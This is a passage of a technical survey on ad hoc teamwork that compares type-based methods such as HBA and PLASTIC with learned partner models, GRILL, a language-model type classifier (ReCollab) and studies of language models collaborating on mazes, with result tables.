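On a 20×20 grid, PLASTIC–Model was first given four hand-written models, none of which matched a student team. It averaged 13.36 captures, compared with 9.97 when the student's own program filled the same position. Its predictions were poor, with a knowledge score K of 0.098, but they were good enough to make it a better teammate than the student's program.

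Better planning explains some of this gain. When PLASTIC–Model knew its teammates' exact behaviour, it also made far more captures than a copy of them did (15.07 against 6.12 with one hand-written team). Barrett and colleagues didn't include a baseline in which the same planner assumed its teammates moved at random, so the test doesn't show how much the four models contributed.

Barrett and colleagues then had the agent watch each student team for 50,000 steps and learn a decision tree for it. With trees for all 29 teams, K rose to 0.301. When they left out the current team's tree to test the agent with an unfamiliar team, K was 0.280, and the agent still beat the student's own program. It also did well with teams from a different year's students, which it had never watched.

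Results improved further if the agent watched its new teammates for 100 steps before joining and combined those observations with its older records. Even ten steps were enough to build a useful model.

Planning was too hard in simulated soccer, so Barrett and colleagues used PLASTIC–Policy instead. The agent first learned a response to each of seven teams by playing 100,000 short games with each one. Six of the teams had competed in the 2013 RoboCup tournament. The agent then joined players from one of these teams in attack. Barrett and colleagues compared PLASTIC–Policy with a single policy trained on the data from all seven teams, and with a *bandit* algorithm, which tries the seven responses and favours those that have scored most often.

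| Game | Single policy | Bandit | PLASTIC–Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attackers against two defenders | Scored in 38.2% of games | 41.8%, after about 10,000 games | As good as an agent told the team, within 25 games |
| Four attackers against five defenders | 35.0% | 35.7%, after about 20,000 games | Significantly better than both from the third game |

PLASTIC–Policy learns from every movement its teammates make, while the bandit learns only from the result of each game, which depends a lot on luck. After five games, PLASTIC–Policy gave the correct team the highest probability 90 per cent of the time, although its average belief in that team took more than 15 games to pass 0.9.

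This is good evidence that the agent can recognise a team quickly. But it had trained with all seven teams, so the soccer tests don't show how it would play with a new one. PLASTIC–Policy stores one response per team, so a mixture of players from two known teams counts as a new team, but PLASTIC–Model can combine its models of individual players. Neither version allows for teammates that learn during play, whereas an HBA candidate can be a learning algorithm.

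### When the other player is a rival

A guaranteed minimum payoff matters more against rivals than among teammates, because a rival may try to exploit the agent. Barrett and colleagues describe several methods that offer some protection. AWESOME, an algorithm for repeated games, learns to exploit an opponent whose strategy never changes and reaches a Nash equilibrium against copies of itself. CMLeS does the same for opponents that remember a limited number of rounds, and plays a maximin strategy against anyone else.

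In poker, Bard and co-authors prepare a portfolio of responses to the opponents they expect. They accept less profit from each response to make it harder to exploit. Like PLASTIC–Policy, their program does most of its computation before the game and only has to choose a response during play.

HBA has no built-in protection of this kind, and a clever opponent could imitate one type and then switch. A designer who expects a strong opponent should limit HBA's responses in a similar way or add the maximin fallback.

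### Learned summaries of the partner

From about 2020, researchers began to replace the list of types with a summary that a neural network learns. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) describes an influential example, LIAM (2021). One network compresses the agent's own observations and actions into a short list of numbers. During training, a second network tries to reconstruct the teammates' observations and actions from those numbers. The reconstruction can succeed only if the numbers contain information about the teammates, so the agent's policy receives them as an extra input.

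MeLIBA, also from 2021, combines learned models of this kind with approximate Bayesian inference. Graph-based policy learning, from the same year, deals with teams whose members come and go. An ordinary network built for three teammates has no input for a fourth, but a graph network can handle any number of players because it represents each one as a node and applies the same calculation to all of them.

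These methods resemble HBA even though they use no list of types. A policy that can remember the whole game and earns the highest possible average payoff with its training partners must do as well as an exact planner whose prior is the mix of those partners. If 20 per cent of the training partners are joiners, the ideal network plays like an HBA agent with a prior of 0.2 on joiners and unlimited planning. Real training only approximates this, but it does the lengthy calculation before the game, so the network can then choose an action almost instantly.

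HBA is easier to change than a trained network. If joiners become more common, the designer edits one number in the prior, while the network needs more training. HBA can also handle a new teammate by adding another belief, though this makes the search larger. A network trained with teams of up to five players might not work with eight.

The network needs diverse training partners for the same reason that HBA needs a good list of candidate types. If every training partner is a joiner, the network gets no practice at recognising a loner. Even with varied partners, a summary of the partner helps only if different partners call for different responses, as the *JaxAHT* comparison suggested. Li and colleagues' TALENTS falls between the two approaches because it learns its types from data but keeps explicit weights over them.

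Teams whose members change are also a practical problem outside games. In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) study a manager agent that divides a project into tasks and assigns them to people and AI workers, who may differ from one project to the next. They tested managers based on GPT-5 on 20 simulated workflows. The managers struggled to complete the goal, respect the constraints and finish quickly at the same time.

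Masters and colleagues consider it suitable to assume a known set of behaviours for AI workers with well-defined jobs. They recommend game theory and multiagent learning for people and more advanced AI workers, who adapt over time. HBA can represent an adapting worker, but only if someone can write down how that worker learns, which is hard to do for a person.

### Partners with different goals

Most research on ad hoc teamwork assumes that cooperation is always worthwhile, but Taylor-Davies and colleagues do not. In their version of level-based foraging, players collect apples, oranges and plums. Each player gets a payoff only from certain fruits, and some fruits take two players to collect. A goal is worth pursuing if the agent wants it and can reach it alone or with a partner who wants it too.

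In their simpler game, two players on a grid each walk to a tile and stay there. A corner is worth 1 to a player who values it, but only if both players go there. The centre is worth 0.2 to anyone who reaches it, alone or not. If the agent believes with probability q that its partner is heading for a corner the agent values, that corner has an expected value of q, so the agent should choose it whenever q is above 0.2.

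HBA can make this kind of comparison without modification if the designer lists one candidate for each combination of goals. Three goals give only eight combinations, but 20 give about a million.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues instead use a method called GRILL. It first learns how to reach each goal by imitating recorded play from hand-written agents. It then uses reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, to learn which goal to choose. A variant, GRILL-M, adds a summary of the partner much like LIAM's.

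GRILL earned more than LIAM, the newer method OMG and the standard learner PPO in both games. The difference was large in foraging, where the other three often tried to collect fruit that was worth nothing to them. More than 90 per cent of GRILL's attempts in foraging were at worthwhile goals, though it worked alone too often when its partner would have helped. In the corner game, when the players had no goals in common, PPO chose the right tile less than 30 per cent of the time.

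All the methods had the same total experience, but GRILL spent two million steps of it imitating agents that already knew how to reach their goals. The other methods had no such examples, so some of GRILL's lead may come from the imitation rather than from separating goals from actions.

The comparison between GRILL and GRILL-M tells more about when it pays to model a partner. In both games, the agent sees a noisy signal of its partner's goals. Taylor-Davies and colleagues varied the noise in foraging:

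| Signal of the partner's goals | Extra payoff from modelling the partner |
|---|---|
| Nearly clear (variance 0.05) | 5.5% |
| Very noisy (variance 1.0) | 95.2% |
| None | 142.6% |

In one experiment, a model of the partner's actions added little when the agent could see the partner's goals, but more than doubled the agent's payoff when it had to infer them from the partner's behaviour. A belief over types should also be useful when the goals are hidden, though the experiment didn't test one.

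### Language models that identify the partner's type

*RECOLLAB* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) keeps a list of types but uses a language model to choose the one that fits. Its agent plays Overcooked with one of five kinds of partner. Four were trained with extra rewards for filling pots, picking up plates, serving soup or a mixture of these tasks, and the fifth with only the ordinary rewards. The agent has a trained response to each kind.

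1. For the first 20 of 400 steps, the agent plays its response to the ordinary partner and watches.
2. A program summarises the partner's behaviour in up to 20 statistics, such as how long it stood near the plates.
3. GPT-5 receives this summary in words, together with the average and spread of each statistic for every type.
4. It also receives the five most similar examples from a store of labelled games, and then names a type.
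5. The agent switches to the matching response and keeps it for the rest of the game.

Wallace and colleagues call the full method ReCollab and the version without step 4's examples CoLLAB. They compared both with a version of PLASTIC that used hand-written likelihoods, and with logistic regression, a simple classifier given the same statistics. Each cell shows the average payoff, with the share of correctly identified partners in brackets.

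| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantage | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the type | 188 | 272 | 188 |
| Logistic regression | 130 (0.96) | 201 (0.69) | 140 (0.81) |
| PLASTIC | 119 (0.81) | 201 (0.69) | 134 (0.58) |
| ReCollab | 121 (0.92) | 182 (0.77) | 146 (0.96) |
| CoLLAB | 103 (0.66) | 150 (0.39) | 66 (0.35) |
| Never adapts | 46 | 190 | 44 |

ReCollab identified partners more accurately than PLASTIC in all three kitchens, though the language model did much worse without the labelled examples. But logistic regression did about as well as ReCollab overall, with far less computation. The statistics seem to contain most of the useful information, and the language model adds little to them.

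Higher accuracy also didn't always bring a higher payoff. In Asymmetric Advantage, ReCollab identified the right type more often than PLASTIC but got a lower payoff, and it did no better than an agent that never adapted. One likely reason is that confusing two partners is harmless when they call for similar responses but can spoil the game when they call for opposite ones. With only five runs per method, chance could also explain many of the smaller differences in payoff.

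Although the agent identified the type with 96 per cent accuracy, it scored 146 in Coordination Ring, against 188 for an agent that knew the type from the start. The 20 steps of watching take up only 5 per cent of the game, so they can't directly explain the gap. Wallace and colleagues found that payoffs fell when the agent watched for more than 20 steps, and suggest that poor cooperation can be hard to escape once it has begun. The agent may also reach positions that its new response wasn't trained on.

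HBA would avoid the risk of committing to a single label, because it keeps updating its belief and weighs the payoff under every type. Goel and colleagues' cooking agent uses a Bayesian belief to identify the partner's skill and a language model to plan, which is the reverse of how ReCollab divides the work.

### Language models as partners

If both players are language models, they can talk, but each must also interpret what the other says. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Two models each saw a copy of the maze with about half the cells hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The models had to agree on each move in ordinary language, with no set format and at most 50 turns.

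The score is the share of the shortest route that the pair completed. If the route has eight steps and the pair stops two steps from the goal, it scores 0.75.

About half the models solved nearly every maze alone when they could see all of it. About a third of the models did significantly worse when they worked alone from two half-hidden copies of the maze. Nearly all the models did worse still when they had to work with a copy of themselves. Scores dropped most for small models trained to imitate larger ones. The models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

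A common cause of failure was that the players never agreed on how to describe the maze. In one game, the first player gave coordinates as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. Because the start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), the mistake didn't show at first.

The opening message mattered a great deal. When OpenAI's o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second, because o3 tended to copy its partner's vague style when it spoke second. Davidson and colleagues also found that o3 greatly improved the result even if it wrote only the first message before a weak model took over. When o3 joined a conversation between two weak models, it helped less the later it joined.

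An explicit belief could help with a misunderstanding like the one about coordinates. The agent would have two candidates, a partner who gives the row first and one who gives the column first. If the partner reports that (1,2) is open, and the agent can see a wall at row 2, column 1, the second candidate becomes very unlikely. But the agent could also just ask, as o3 in effect did by stating its system at the start. When partners can talk reliably, asking is often easier than inferring. Outside such narrow cases, HBA would need a programme that gives the probability of every sentence a partner might say, which is hard to write.

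### Where a list of types is worth the trouble

HBA is most useful when a few behaviours cover the likely partners, those behaviours require different responses, and the agent has no time to learn from scratch. It also suits a designer who wants to see what the agent believes, or to add a new behaviour without retraining the agent.

HBA is less useful when one response works with nearly everyone or when the partner's goals are obvious. If nobody can write the candidate types but many recorded games are available, PLASTIC or a learned summary is the more natural choice. For a robot that moves between tasks, an estimate of its partner's abilities may be more useful than types specific to one game. If the state is hidden and the partner's own beliefs matter, an interactive POMDP fits better, as long as the game is small enough to solve.

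| Method | What it needs beforehand | What it learns during play | How fast it adapts | With an unfamiliar partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action frequencies | Nothing about the partner | How often the partner takes each action | Slowly, with separate counts for each situation | Learns stable habits in time |
| Playbook or plan library | Team plans, or goals and their steps | Which plan or goal fits | Within a few actions, if the plans differ early | May find no plan that fits |
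| HBA | Behaviours written as programmes, and a way to simulate the game | A belief over the programmes | Within a few rounds, if the programmes differ | Uses the closest candidate, but can get stuck |
| PLASTIC–Model | Hand-written models or records of past teammates, and a way to simulate the game | A damped belief over the models | More slowly than Bayes' rule with the same models | Did well with new student teams in pursuit |
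| PLASTIC–Policy | Long training with each past team | Which past team is most similar | Within about five short soccer games | Untested in the soccer experiments |
| Learned summary (LIAM, MeLIBA) | Long training with many partners | A list of numbers describing the partner | From the first moves | Depends on how varied the training partners were |
| ReCollab | Known types, a response to each and labelled games | One type label | After 20 steps, then never again | Has to choose one of the known types |
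| Conversation between language models | General training and a common language | Shared terms for the task | Depends heavily on the first message | Can ask questions, but 2025 models often failed to settle terms |
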